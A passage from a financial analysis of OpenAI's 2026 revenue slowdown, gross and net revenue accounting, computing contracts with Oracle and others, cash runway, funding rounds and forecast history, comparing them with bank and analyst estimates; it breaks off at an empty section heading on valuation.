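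This is still a very fast start compared with other advertising businesses. Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's early years, compares it with the first year of Google's AdWords, which earned $169 million after adjusting for inflation, and of Facebook's News Feed ads, which earned $80 million. But he calculates that if OpenAI matched Google's growth over the first five years, it would fall $67 billion short of $100 billion. OpenAI plans to reach $100 billion in about four years. Google took about 17 years and Meta, Facebook's parent company, took about 15, according to Rolfes.

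OpenAI began selling ads with about 900 million weekly users, a large advantage over the young Google and Facebook. It also argues that its ads should be valuable because people come to ChatGPT with clear goals, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. But Battelle points out that Google and Facebook grew while companies were moving their advertising budgets online. In 2001, less than 5% of marketing budgets went to digital advertising, compared with more than 70% of advertising spending now. Google and Meta receive more than half of digital spending, so OpenAI would have to win much of its revenue from them.

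OpenAI would also have to earn more from each user than Meta and Google did at the same stage. With 2.75 billion weekly users, $100 billion is about $36 per user. Rolfes's figures imply about $30 per monthly user for Meta when it reached $100 billion, and at most $23 for Google. Weekly users are a more active group than monthly users, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. *Meta's ad revenue gains 26%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta has since gone far beyond that level, with $63.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. So high revenue per user is achievable, at least for a company with many years of data on what makes people click and buy. OpenAI has less than a year of such data, and some advertising agencies said in late August that they weren't seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

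A shortfall in advertising alone could erase the cash surplus that OpenAI forecast for 2030. Rolfes expects ads to have a gross margin of 33% or less. At 33%, losing $67 billion of advertising revenue would cost OpenAI about $22 billion and shrink the surplus from $39 billion to $17 billion. But the loss would probably be much larger, because most of the cost in his calculation is inference, which OpenAI has to pay for whether or not free users see ads. The whole surplus would disappear if each dollar of lost revenue reduced OpenAI's cash by more than about 58 cents. OpenAI could limit the loss by offering free users less, but that would make its user target harder to reach.

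### The $70 billion figure and how partner sales count

In late September 2026, media reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, based on information investors had received. About two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that it was close to $50 billion, based on documents shared with OpenAI's backers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. A person familiar with the matter separately confirmed the lower figure to Reuters, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*.

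The $20 billion drop in OpenAI's reported annualized revenue over two weeks reflected a difference in how sales were counted, not a loss of sales. The higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, according to sources cited by Mills (2026) in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. SnipVote's *OpenAI annualised revenues $20B less than previously signalled* (2026), which consists of AI-written summaries of a CNBC report, gives the same explanation.

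Suppose a company pays a cloud provider $100 to use an OpenAI model, and the provider keeps $80 and passes $20 to OpenAI. OpenAI would record $100 of revenue and an $80 cost under the gross method, or just $20 of revenue under the net method. It has $20 left either way. Accounting rules permit both methods, depending mainly on which company controls the service before the customer receives it. OpenAI normally uses the net method for some of its partner sales.

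OpenAI's quarterly results support this explanation. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. An annual pace of $70 billion in September would mean about $5.8 billion that month, leaving $4.2 billion for July and August, or $2.1 billion a month. That is less than OpenAI's monthly average in the second quarter, even though 鲍 reports that annualized revenue rose by about 20% in July after the release of new models. An annual pace of $50 billion would mean $4.2 billion in September and about $2.9 billion in each of the two earlier months, which fits the other reports much better.

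The choice of method matters most in comparisons. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was about $7 billion less than Anthropic's. If the September ratio of 70 to 50 held for the whole quarter, OpenAI would have reported about $14 billion by the gross method, and the gap would have been $3 billion. Its adjusted operating margin would have been −78% instead of −109%, on the same dollar loss.

The right figure for judging the forecast is $50 billion. The July forecast of $36 billion in revenue for 2026 is close to what OpenAI will earn by the net method, so its 2030 figure most likely uses that method too.

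Annualized revenue remains a loose measure even after the correction. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI combines revenue from active subscriptions with a projection, based on recent usage, of how much customers will use its other products. Subscription income is fairly predictable, but businesses that pay by usage can cut their spending at any time. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure.

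### The slowdown in late 2026

The Wall Street Journal reported on 3 December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. It cited a person who said this was about 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter, which would put that outlook at around $62 billion.

The Journal's sources mainly blamed the latest model, GPT-6.2. Forlini mentions a tester who "genuinely hated" some aspects of it and preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming, though he praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. 박 (2026) reports in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* that neither consumers nor businesses increased their spending as much as OpenAI had expected. Google and Amazon also added to the competition with well-received new models.

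OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business". It cited the doubling of enterprise revenue, advertising and new opportunities in cybersecurity. It also said it was still in the "very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential. The enterprise figure covers the third quarter, before the slowdown, so it doesn't contradict the report. Advertising grew during the autumn, but even at $3 billion it would be only 6% of annualized revenue. Since total revenue stayed flat while advertising grew, the rest of the business probably grew very little and may have shrunk slightly.

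Two months is too short to establish a trend. Sales had picked up quickly after the model releases in July, and OpenAI is preparing a new family of models for markets such as cybersecurity. Growth seems to have stopped because of a disappointing release, so a successful one could restart it. But a longer pause would make the plan for 2027 much harder to meet. If revenue stayed flat until the end of March, OpenAI would earn $12.5 billion in the first quarter and need $92.5 billion in the remaining nine months. Sales would then have to grow by about 17% a month, instead of 11%, to reach $105 billion for the year.

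If sales stayed at the current pace throughout 2027, OpenAI's revenue would be $50 billion. That is less than half of its latest forecast for the year, and $12 billion below the $62 billion it expected in early 2026.

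## Computing contracts and the money to pay for them

Flat sales would be a bigger problem for OpenAI because it has already ordered much of its future computing and cannot cut its costs to match. The cloud company Oracle alone expects about $60 billion a year from OpenAI once its data centers are running, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of November 2026.

### The main contracts

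In November 2025, the venture investor Tunguz added up OpenAI's announced deals with seven suppliers and got $1.15 trillion. The total includes both amounts from signed contracts and estimates.

| Supplier | $ billion | Years | What is known of the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 350 | 2026–2032 (estimate) | 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's own chips; price undisclosed |
| Oracle | 300 | five years at the full rate | Cloud contract for 4.5 gigawatts |
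| Microsoft | 250 | 2025–2031 (estimate) | Additional cloud services; length undisclosed |
| Nvidia | 100 | from late 2026 | At least 10 gigawatts of chips; the sum is Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI |
| AMD | 90 | from late 2026 | 6 gigawatts of chips; the sum is potential revenue |
| Amazon | 38 | 2025–2031 | Signed cloud contract |
| CoreWeave | 22 | to 2029 | Three signed contracts for data center use |

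Nvidia planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, so the Nvidia entry doesn't belong in a list of OpenAI's spending. The list also leaves out the cost of the chips, which would be $350 billion for 10 gigawatts at the $35 billion per gigawatt that Tunguz uses for Broadcom. By February 2026 the planned investment had fallen to $30 billion, according to The Manila Times' *OpenAI expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026).

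In return for OpenAI's chip orders, AMD gave it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, at one cent each. If OpenAI earns and sells those shares, it recovers part of what it pays for the chips.

The Amazon figure is out of date. In February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced that OpenAI would buy another $100 billion of cloud services over eight years and that Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

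The four cloud contracts, which add up to $610 billion in the table, are the firmer part of the list. Oracle's own filings contain some evidence of its contract. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, points out that Oracle told regulators in June 2025 that it had signed a contract worth more than $30 billion a year from its 2028 fiscal year, without naming the customer. Five years at that rate would be $150 billion, half the amount the press later reported. The deal probably grew during 2025, since Tunguz cites Oracle's later earnings calls for the $60 billion a year.

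None of the suppliers has published what OpenAI would owe if it canceled. The best available estimate, by Rolfes, puts OpenAI's committed computing at $15 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2027 and $80 billion in 2028. OpenAI planned to spend $121 billion on research computing alone in 2028, so by his figures at least $41 billion of that was still optional in June 2026. Tunguz's schedule has $112 billion falling due in 2028, which would leave as little as $9 billion optional. OpenAI could therefore cut some of its research spending, as it claims, but outsiders can't tell how much.

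Rolfes is more pessimistic and concludes that the commitments will exceed OpenAI's revenue in 2028. But he compares them with the $62 billion in revenue that OpenAI forecast for 2027, and its forecast for 2028 was almost twice as high. He would still be right if revenue stayed at $50 billion.

### Why the totals differ

Four totals for OpenAI's computing plans appear in news reports, often as if they were rival estimates of one sum.

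| Total | Origin | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.4 trillion | Altman, 2025 | Developing 30 gigawatts of capacity | about eight years |
| $1.15–1.2 trillion | Tunguz, Rolfes | Announced deals with suppliers, at full length | into the 2030s |
| About $600 billion | OpenAI to investors, February 2026 | Spending on computing | to 2030 |
| About $856 billion | OpenAI presentation, July 2026 | Computing power and infrastructure | 2026–2030 |

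Much of the difference comes from the end date. In Tunguz's schedule, OpenAI pays $650 billion by the end of 2030 and the remaining $500 billion afterwards. The first amount is close to the $600 billion figure that OpenAI gave investors in February. News reports described that figure as a reduction from $1.4 trillion, but OpenAI could have given both figures without canceling any contracts.

The match is partly luck. Tunguz calls his schedule a guess, with a margin of error of 30% to 50%, and its figures for the early years are clearly too low. It lists $14 billion in payments by OpenAI for 2026, whereas Epoch AI put the company's computing budget for that year at about $50 billion.

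Lists of deals can also count the same equipment twice. Oracle buys Nvidia chips to fill the data centers that OpenAI rents, so a total that includes both Oracle's contract and Nvidia's chips may count some chips both as hardware and as part of the rent. Rolfes notes that the published commitments overlap and that no outsider has reconciled them. He would think better of OpenAI if the reconciled total were less than $400 billion and the contracts had clear exits.

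His own note adds to the confusion by giving $665 billion as OpenAI's cumulative cash burn through 2030. The Information reported that sum as the cost of training and running models, and OpenAI expects to pay most of it out of revenue. OpenAI's highest reported forecast of cash burn for the period is less than half that.

### How partners finance the data centers

Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and Oracle’s $300B Stargate Deal* describes the Oracle contract as covering 4.5 gigawatts of new capacity. Oracle pays the upfront costs of leasing the buildings, buying the chips and installing the power and cooling equipment. It then earns the money back by charging OpenAI to use the finished data centers.

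Renting a gigawatt of computing capacity from Oracle instead of building it would lower OpenAI's cash burn in the first year by about $33 billion, but OpenAI would pay about $20 billion more in total over five years. Altman's figures of $1.4 trillion and 30 gigawatts work out to about $47 billion per gigawatt, which OpenAI would have to spend before it could use the capacity. Oracle's $300 billion contract for 4.5 gigawatts over five years works out to about $13.3 billion per gigawatt per year, close to the $13.6 billion that OpenAI paid in 2025. Over five years, that comes to about $67 billion per gigawatt. The extra $20 billion has to cover electricity, staff, interest and Oracle's profit.

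Oracle's accounts show the financial burden it has taken on. In the three months to the end of August 2026, its cloud infrastructure business brought in $7.4 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. Over the same period, the company invested $28.5 billion and its free cash flow was negative $5.4 billion, according to 自由時報's *甲骨文股價重挫逾9％！OpenAI營收成長停滯，AI算力投資浮現債務風險* (2026). It had also signed leases worth about $288 billion that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers.

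Stan argues that OpenAI's planned computing spending can rise while its forecast cash burn falls because partners finance much of the construction. The planned spending rose from about $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, while forecast cash burn through 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July.

Her comparison uses two different starting dates. The burn in the February forecast was only $179 billion, so it rose by $99 billion between February and July. Computing spending rose by $256 billion, or by $191 billion measured from The Information's $665 billion. OpenAI therefore expected to cover between $92 billion and $157 billion of the added computing spending without burning more cash.

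Partner financing can explain some of this if the July total includes equipment that others buy and OpenAI pays for after 2030. Higher expected revenue is at least as important. Between the two forecasts, OpenAI raised its revenue projection for 2030 alone by about $70 billion. If it doesn't make those sales, it will burn more cash than forecast unless it cancels some of the spending.

### Who bears the loss if revenue falls short

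If OpenAI couldn't keep paying for its computing capacity, its shareholders would lose first, because the company would already have spent their money on it. Its suppliers would lose next, and Oracle is the most exposed of them. Oracle's backlog, the contracted revenue it has yet to earn, was $664 billion at the end of August. If that still includes all of OpenAI's $300 billion contract, OpenAI accounts for about 45% of the backlog.

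Oracle's obligations also last longer than OpenAI's. The contract reportedly runs for five years, while the leases that have yet to begin run for 15 to 19. If Oracle paid the $288 billion in equal yearly amounts, it would still owe about $190 billion to $210 billion after five years. Advisor Perspectives' *Oracle Is Having Its Own ‘Code Red’ AI Moment* (2025) warned that Oracle could be left paying rent on empty buildings if OpenAI backed out. Some of the leased buildings may be for other customers.

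Oracle has some protection if OpenAI cannot pay, because it pays for equipment late in construction and could stop before installing chips that nobody had rented. Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk has also said that the company can reassign unused computing power very quickly. How much this helps depends on why OpenAI is short of money. If its customers had left for Anthropic or Google, those companies would need more computing power and might take over the space. If demand for AI in general had disappointed, Oracle would be competing with other data center operators for tenants.

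On 20 November 2026 Oracle announced that it had secured all the funding needed to fulfill its OpenAI contract. The money came from sales of shares and bonds that month and from vendor financing, in which equipment suppliers provide credit, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026) puts the November sales at $20 billion. Oracle expects its free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of its 2028 fiscal year. The announcement concerns Oracle's ability to build the data centers, not OpenAI's ability to pay for them, and Oracle's new shareholders and lenders now carry part of the risk that OpenAI cannot pay.

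Broadcom reportedly tried to pass some of its own risk on when it asked for Microsoft's guarantee on the first Jalapeño chips.

At a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government might guarantee the loans that pay for AI chips, which she called a "backstop". Such a guarantee lowers the interest rate because the government, using taxpayers' money, repays the lenders if the borrower can't. After an outcry, Friar wrote the same day that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had muddied her point. Altman said the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers.

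### The fall in technology shares on 4 December 2026

Investors sold technology stocks after the Wall Street Journal reported, late on 3 December, that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing. The next day the Nasdaq fell 2.37% and technology stocks in the S&P 500 fell more than 3.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Shares in companies that do business with OpenAI fell further.

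| Company | Change on 4 December | Relation to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −12% | Rents computing to it |
| Oracle | more than −9% | Builds data centers for it |
| AMD | −8% | Sells it chips |
| Broadcom | almost −8% | Develops its own chip with it |
| Nvidia | −7.8% | Sells it chips and invests in it |
| SoftBank (Tokyo) | −7% | Large shareholder |
| Microsoft | more than −3% during the day | Large shareholder and supplier |
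| Anthropic | +4% | Main rival |

The figure for Microsoft comes from International Business Times' *Microsoft Shares Slide 3% as Report OpenAI Is Missing Revenue Targets* (2026). Most of the others come from Deutscher's *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (2026). Deutscher also gives a second cause, which is that Nvidia was about to miss the deadline for filing its quarterly report while regulators were examining its accounting. That probably explains much of Nvidia's own fall and some of the fall in other chip makers' shares. The government had also published weak employment figures that morning, although shares outside technology held up fairly well.

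SoftBank's shares showed the clearest reaction to OpenAI. They were up 15% in early trading in Tokyo but finished down 7%, before the New York market opened. Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to the Journal's report. Anthropic's rise suggests investors were worried less about demand for AI in general than about OpenAI and the companies waiting for its payments.

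Lenders were also worried. The yearly cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years reached a record 3.88% of the insured amount, or $388,000 on $10 million of bonds. Oracle's shares had already lost about half their value during 2026, so the report added to existing concern. 自由時報 found no sign that OpenAI had canceled its contract.

### Microsoft's share of revenue

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft kept the revenue share at 20% but capped the total OpenAI has to pay through 2030 at $38 billion, according to Rolfes. They also agreed that OpenAI could sell its models through any cloud provider.

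Rolfes estimates that the cap saves OpenAI $70 billion to $97 billion. He calculates that uncapped payments would have come to $108 billion to $135 billion under OpenAI's own revenue projections, then subtracts $38 billion. At a rate of 20%, those payments imply total revenue of $540 billion to $675 billion. His estimate is therefore only as reliable as OpenAI's projections. The table applies the same calculation to two other revenue paths, assuming that the cap covers payments from the start of 2026.

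| Revenue path, $ billion | Total revenue to 2030 | Payments without a cap | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolfes, lower case | 540 | 108 | 70 |
| Rolfes, upper case | 675 | 135 | 97 |
| OpenAI's July 2026 forecast | 840 | 168 | 130 |
| 35 in 2026, then 50 a year | 235 | 47 | 9 |

If OpenAI's sales stayed at their current pace, the cap would be worth only about $9 billion over five years. It would be worth more if sales grew quickly.

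The relief also comes late, in the autumn of 2028 under the early-2026 forecast, when OpenAI's cumulative sales would reach $190 billion and its payments would hit the $38 billion cap. Until then OpenAI pays the full 20%, during the years in which it expects to burn the most cash. From 2029 it would pay nothing, and on revenue of $275 billion in 2030 it would keep $55 billion that would otherwise go to Microsoft.

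That is more than the $39 billion cash surplus that OpenAI forecast for 2030, and Rolfes concludes that OpenAI could not become profitable that year without the cap. But OpenAI made the forecast in February, before the April agreement, so it must either have expected to pay less than 20% by 2030 or have expected a surplus even after the payments. If OpenAI assumed the full 20%, the cap would raise the 2030 surplus to about $94 billion.

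The companies have not disclosed what happens after 2030. The possibilities range from the payments ending to the 20% rate returning without a cap. On the $350 billion of revenue in OpenAI's July forecast, an uncapped 20% would cost $70 billion a year, which could push OpenAI back into losses if it had just reached break-even.

### How long the cash lasts

OpenAI held about $40 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2025, and investors committed $122 billion in the round that closed in March 2026. The first column of figures below subtracts the cash burn in the early-2026 forecast. The second uses the burn that The Information reported in December for 2026 and 2027, and adds $11 billion that OpenAI raised in November.

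| $ billion | Early-2026 forecast | December 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and securities, end of 2025 | 40 | 40 |
| March 2026 round | +122 | +122 |
| November 2026 funding | – | +11 |
| Burn in 2026 | −25 | −45 |
| Burn in 2027 | −57 | −40 |
| Left at the end of 2027 | 80 | 88 |
| Burn in 2028 | −85 | −85 (early-2026 figure) |
| Left at the end of 2028 | −5 | +3 |

Under the early forecast, OpenAI runs out of money in December 2028. Under the newer figures, its money lasts until January 2029, if it burns cash that year at the rate it forecast. The Financial Times has also reported that OpenAI's money would last until 2028, but that estimate may rest on the same documents, so it adds only modest support for the date.

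OpenAI's money could run out sooner if the company had less than $40 billion at the end of 2025. The audited accounts show less cash than that, probably because the $40 billion also includes securities, which are nearly as useful as cash if OpenAI can sell them quickly. At the 2028 rate of spending, each $10 billion missing from the total would make the money run out about six weeks earlier.

Some of the March round was also conditional. Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion, with $15 billion paid at first and the other $35 billion once certain conditions were met. Without that $35 billion, OpenAI would run out of cash in July 2028 on the early forecast and in August on the newer figures.

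Weak sales would have a similar effect. Suppose OpenAI's revenue in 2027 were $50 billion, $55 billion less than it expects. At a gross margin of 33%, lower inference costs would offset two-thirds of the shortfall, and the cash left at the end of 2027 would fall from $88 billion to about $70 billion. If OpenAI had to pay for the unused capacity anyway, it would have only $33 billion left, enough to last until about May 2028.

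OpenAI needs to raise money well before it runs out, because suppliers and investors would hesitate to deal with a company that had only a few months of cash left. Under the July forecast, OpenAI will burn $278 billion by the end of 2030, which is $105 billion more than the combined $173 billion it held at the end of 2025 and has raised since. HSBC estimated a funding gap about twice as large.

### New funding, debt and the stock market listing

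The March 2026 round valued OpenAI at $852 billion. In September the company set out to raise at least $30 billion more. Investors told Reuters that OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.5 trillion, while Bloomberg and the Financial Times reported about $1.4 trillion. After AI shares fell, OpenAI reduced the round to at most $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI had received the first $11 billion by 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首期融资110亿美元到账 估值升至1.25万亿美元* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The investors in that part included the fund managers Coatue and T. Rowe Price. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) adds SoftBank and MGX, an investment company from the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI expected to receive the rest within weeks and was working with banks to sell shares to wealthy individuals and small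 investors.

By the start of December, OpenAI had not filled its $20 billion funding round and had given investors more time, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients was interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that investors were frustrated by how little OpenAI reveals about its finances and worried about how fast it uses cash. Anthropic's listing in November also gave investors another way to invest in AI, and one investor in both companies called OpenAI its "biggest loser".

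The difficulty is at least partly the price. A valuation of $1.25 trillion is 47% higher than the one in March, and OpenAI could probably find more buyers at a lower one. But $20 billion would last only a little over five months at the 2026 rate of cash burn.

OpenAI also can't easily borrow the money it lacks. In October 2024 it arranged a $4 billion credit line with a group of banks, which would cover about a month of its 2026 shortfall. Lenders prefer borrowers whose profits cover the interest, so partners such as Oracle have taken on most of the debt behind OpenAI's data centers. Some Oracle bonds that mature in 2031 were yielding more than 8.5% in early December. Borrowing $105 billion at that rate would add about $9 billion a year to OpenAI's costs, and OpenAI would probably have to pay a higher rate than Oracle because it is losing money.

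The stock market is the most likely source of a sum that large. In June 2026, OpenAI applied confidentially to list its shares, which lets regulators review its accounts before the public sees them. It later postponed the listing, citing safety, and now plans to list in the first half of 2027. Companies often sell 5% to 10% of their shares when they list, and Rolfes uses that range for AI companies. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that would raise between $62 billion and $125 billion. Selling 10% would cover the $105 billion that OpenAI still needs under its July forecast, while selling 5% would leave it about $43 billion short.

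## How the forecast has changed and how it compares

OpenAI used to expect to need less outside money. In early 2025, it projected that it would take in slightly more cash than it paid out over the five years from 2026 to 2030.

### Five forecasts since early 2025

The Decoder lists the yearly cash flow in three of OpenAI's forecasts, using figures from The Information. Negative numbers are cash burn. The press first reported the summer 2025 forecast that September.

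| $ billion | Early 2025 | Summer 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 (result) |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 |
| Total, 2026–2030 | +14 | −69 | −179 |

The first total may be a little too high. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forecasts Spending Will Jump to $115 Billion Through 2029* cites an April 2025 report with the same $46 billion of burn from 2025 to 2028, but a surplus of only about $2 billion in 2029. That would lower the five-year total to about −$44 billion.

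OpenAI has since made at least two more forecasts for the same five years. In May 2026 it expected to burn about $305 billion, and in July about $278 billion, according to Stan. 鲍 attributes the improvement partly to better sales. The July total is still $99 billion higher than the early-2026 forecast behind the April reports, so those reports now understate how much cash OpenAI expects to use.

The first three forecasts have similar figures for 2030. Almost all of the change is in the years before, and the expected cash burn for 2028 rose nearly eightfold. As a result, the improvement in cash flow that OpenAI expects between 2029 and 2030 grew from $29 billion in the early-2025 forecast to $46 billion in the summer forecast and $90 billion in the early-2026 forecast.

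OpenAI still forecast a surplus for 2030 because it raised its cost forecasts for the early years and its revenue forecasts for the later ones. According to *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025), the summer 2025 documents forecast that the company would burn 57% of its revenue in both 2026 and 2027. Burns of $17 billion and $35 billion therefore imply revenue of about $30 billion and $61 billion, almost the same as in the early-2026 forecast. But expected burn for those two years rose by $30 billion, so the increase came from costs. Forecast revenue for 2030 rose from about $200 billion to roughly $275 billion.

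### Whether 2030 is still positive

The reports on the May and July forecasts give only five-year totals, so they don't show whether OpenAI still expects a cash surplus in 2030.

In a July PitchBook note titled *OpenAI*, Rolfes (2026) cites company projections that OpenAI will burn about $27 billion in 2026 and $63 billion in 2027. Subtracting both from the July total leaves $188 billion of burn for 2028 to 2030. If OpenAI still expected a $39 billion surplus in 2030, its projected burn for 2028 and 2029 combined would be $227 billion, compared with $136 billion in the early-2026 forecast. If it still expected to burn $136 billion in those two years, its projection for 2030 would be a $52 billion deficit.

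The totals may also measure different things. News reports call the early-2026 figures "cash burn" and the May and July figures "negative free cash flow". Many writers use the terms interchangeably, but Rolfes uses "burn" for cash lost in daily operations and also subtracts equipment purchases and investments to get free cash flow. For 2028 he estimates a burn of $85 billion and a free cash flow of −$110 billion, a difference of $25 billion. If the early-2026 forecast left out the same items, and they cost $25 billion in four of the five years, they would explain the whole $99 billion. This is only an illustration, because the $25 billion is PitchBook's estimate and the reports on the July forecast don't define its terms.

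The expected burn for 2026 and 2027 combined has changed little since February. It was $82 billion in the early-2026 forecast and $90 billion in the projections that Rolfes cites. The December figures, $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027, add up to $85 billion. OpenAI now expects more of that burn in 2026 and less in 2027, when it hopes to triple its revenue. If the July total is really worse than the early-2026 one, nearly all of the difference must come from the years after 2027.

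### Forecasts and results

OpenAI has forecast its annual revenue fairly well and its costs badly.

| | Forecast or target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.0 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Cash burn, 2025 | $9 billion | $8 billion |
| Adjusted gross margin, 2025 | 46% | 33% |
| Weekly users, end of 2025 | 1 billion | 910 million in early 2026 |
| Revenue, 2026 | $30 billion | about $35 billion |
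| Cash burn, 2026 | $25 billion | about $45 billion |
| Annualized revenue, late 2026 | about $62 billion | about $50 billion |

OpenAI's good result against its forecast for 2025 cash burn is a weak test of its forecasting, because it made that forecast when more than half the year was over. It burned $1 billion more than it had forecast in early 2025.

The forecast for 2026 is a better test. OpenAI is on course to sell about $5 billion more than it forecast at the start of the year, but it expects to burn 80% more cash, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). If revenue roughly equals the cash that customers pay, OpenAI planned to spend $55 billion ($30 billion of revenue plus $25 billion of burn) and now expects to spend about $80 billion, or about 45% more. The expected burn for 2026 is also more than five times the early-2025 forecast.

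Most of the excess came after March. OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so a total of $45 billion means an average of about $14 billion in each of the other three. That is more than its adjusted operating loss in either the second or the third quarter, whereas in 2025 its cash burn was much smaller than its loss. It may now be paying overdue bills, paying suppliers in advance or buying more equipment, but the reports on the $45 billion don't break it down.

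OpenAI's internal sales targets seem to have been more ambitious than the forecasts it gave investors. It missed several monthly revenue targets early in 2026, according to PitchBook's *OpenAI* (2026), and fell about 20% short of its outlook for the fourth quarter. 虎嗅网 mentions an even higher expectation from October of at least $70 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year. The shortfall against that figure would be almost 30%, but the $70 billion may count partner sales in full.

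Forecasts for 2030 can't be tested yet, but OpenAI's 2026 forecast of that year's spending was off by about $25 billion. OpenAI expected a $39 billion surplus in 2030. Because its planned spending for 2030 is several times its 2026 spending, a much smaller percentage error than in 2026 could eliminate that surplus.

### The $665 billion figure

OpenAI plans to spend $665 billion on training and running its models through 2030. Some reports call that figure its cash burn, but The Information, which first reported the forecast, listed spending and cash burn separately.

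The confusion goes back at least to an earlier version of The Decoder's article. The key points at the top listed "a cumulative cash burn of $665 billion by 2030", about $111 billion more than before, although the text below them described the figures correctly. Rolfes, who lists the article among his references, combined the same two numbers in his June note. The yearly forecasts show that expected burn rose by $110 billion between summer 2025 and early 2026, which matches the $111 billion, but it rose to $179 billion rather than $665 billion.

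In a September article, Fortune (2025) made the opposite mistake, describing OpenAI's projected cash burn of $115 billion through 2029 as "spending". The same article says OpenAI expected to spend more than $150 billion on computing alone from 2025 through 2030.

### What banks and analysts expect

HSBC's estimate from November 2025 is the most detailed of the pessimistic ones. Lichtenberg (2025), in *OpenAI won’t make money by 2030*, reports its main assumptions:

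- 44% of the world's adults use OpenAI's products in 2030, up from 10% in 2025.
- Revenue reaches more than $213 billion in 2030, helped by a higher share of paying users and some advertising.
- Cloud computing and AI infrastructure cost $792 billion from late 2025 to 2030.

On these assumptions, OpenAI is still unprofitable in 2030 and is $207 billion short of the money it needs to pay for its plans. Lichtenberg also describes the $207 billion, incorrectly, as computing that OpenAI needs.

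HSBC expected slightly higher sales in 2030 than OpenAI, which at the time forecast about $200 billion. HSBC was pessimistic because its cost estimate included new cloud contracts with Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's July forecast now includes $856 billion for computing and infrastructure, more than HSBC estimated. The two forecasts now differ mainly on revenue, with OpenAI expecting $350 billion in 2030, about 64% more than HSBC.

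Aigazine, a website that relays HSBC's figures from the Financial Times, gives a breakdown for 2029.

| HSBC's estimate for 2029 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 153.8 |
| Cost of revenue | −75.4 |
| Research and development | −140.7 |
| Sales and administration | −15.4 |
| Microsoft's revenue share | −30.8 |
| Operating loss | −108.4 |

The implied gross margin is 51%, just below the range OpenAI forecasts, so HSBC didn't assume that inference would stay as expensive as in 2025. Research spending alone is more than 90% of revenue. The figure for the payment to Microsoft is out of date, because the companies agreed on a cap in April 2026. If OpenAI had reached the cap by 2029, the loss would be about $78 billion.

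Since HSBC estimated the gap, investors have committed $133 billion to OpenAI. That would cover almost two-thirds of the gap, or less if the bank had already counted some of the money. HSBC also calculated that OpenAI could add $194 billion of revenue by raising the share of users who pay from 10% to 20%. In the autumn of 2026 that share was still about 10%, with just over 100 million paying users out of more than a billion.

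Deutsche Bank expected OpenAI to have a negative cash flow of $143 billion from 2024 to 2029, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s forecast $143 billion loss raises stakes for AI monetization*. The figure is cash flow, although the headline calls it a loss. It was $25 billion worse than the $118 billion in OpenAI's summer 2025 forecast for the same years. A few months later, OpenAI's own figure was $228 billion.

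In a more recent note, from July, Rolfes expects OpenAI to break even in about 2030, with training costs included. This agrees with the April reports, but it is not independent confirmation because he extends OpenAI's own projections.

In *OpenAI*, the research firm Creative Strategies is more favorable, judging OpenAI's target of more than $280 billion in revenue in 2030 achievable. It bases this on company disclosures, business surveys, developer activity and its own model of consumer demand. Its main scenario leaves out advertising, from which OpenAI projects $100 billion, so subscriptions, developers and other products would have to bring in about that much more than OpenAI expects from them. Reaching the target also might not make OpenAI profitable, as the 2026 cost figures illustrate.

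### What the valuation requires

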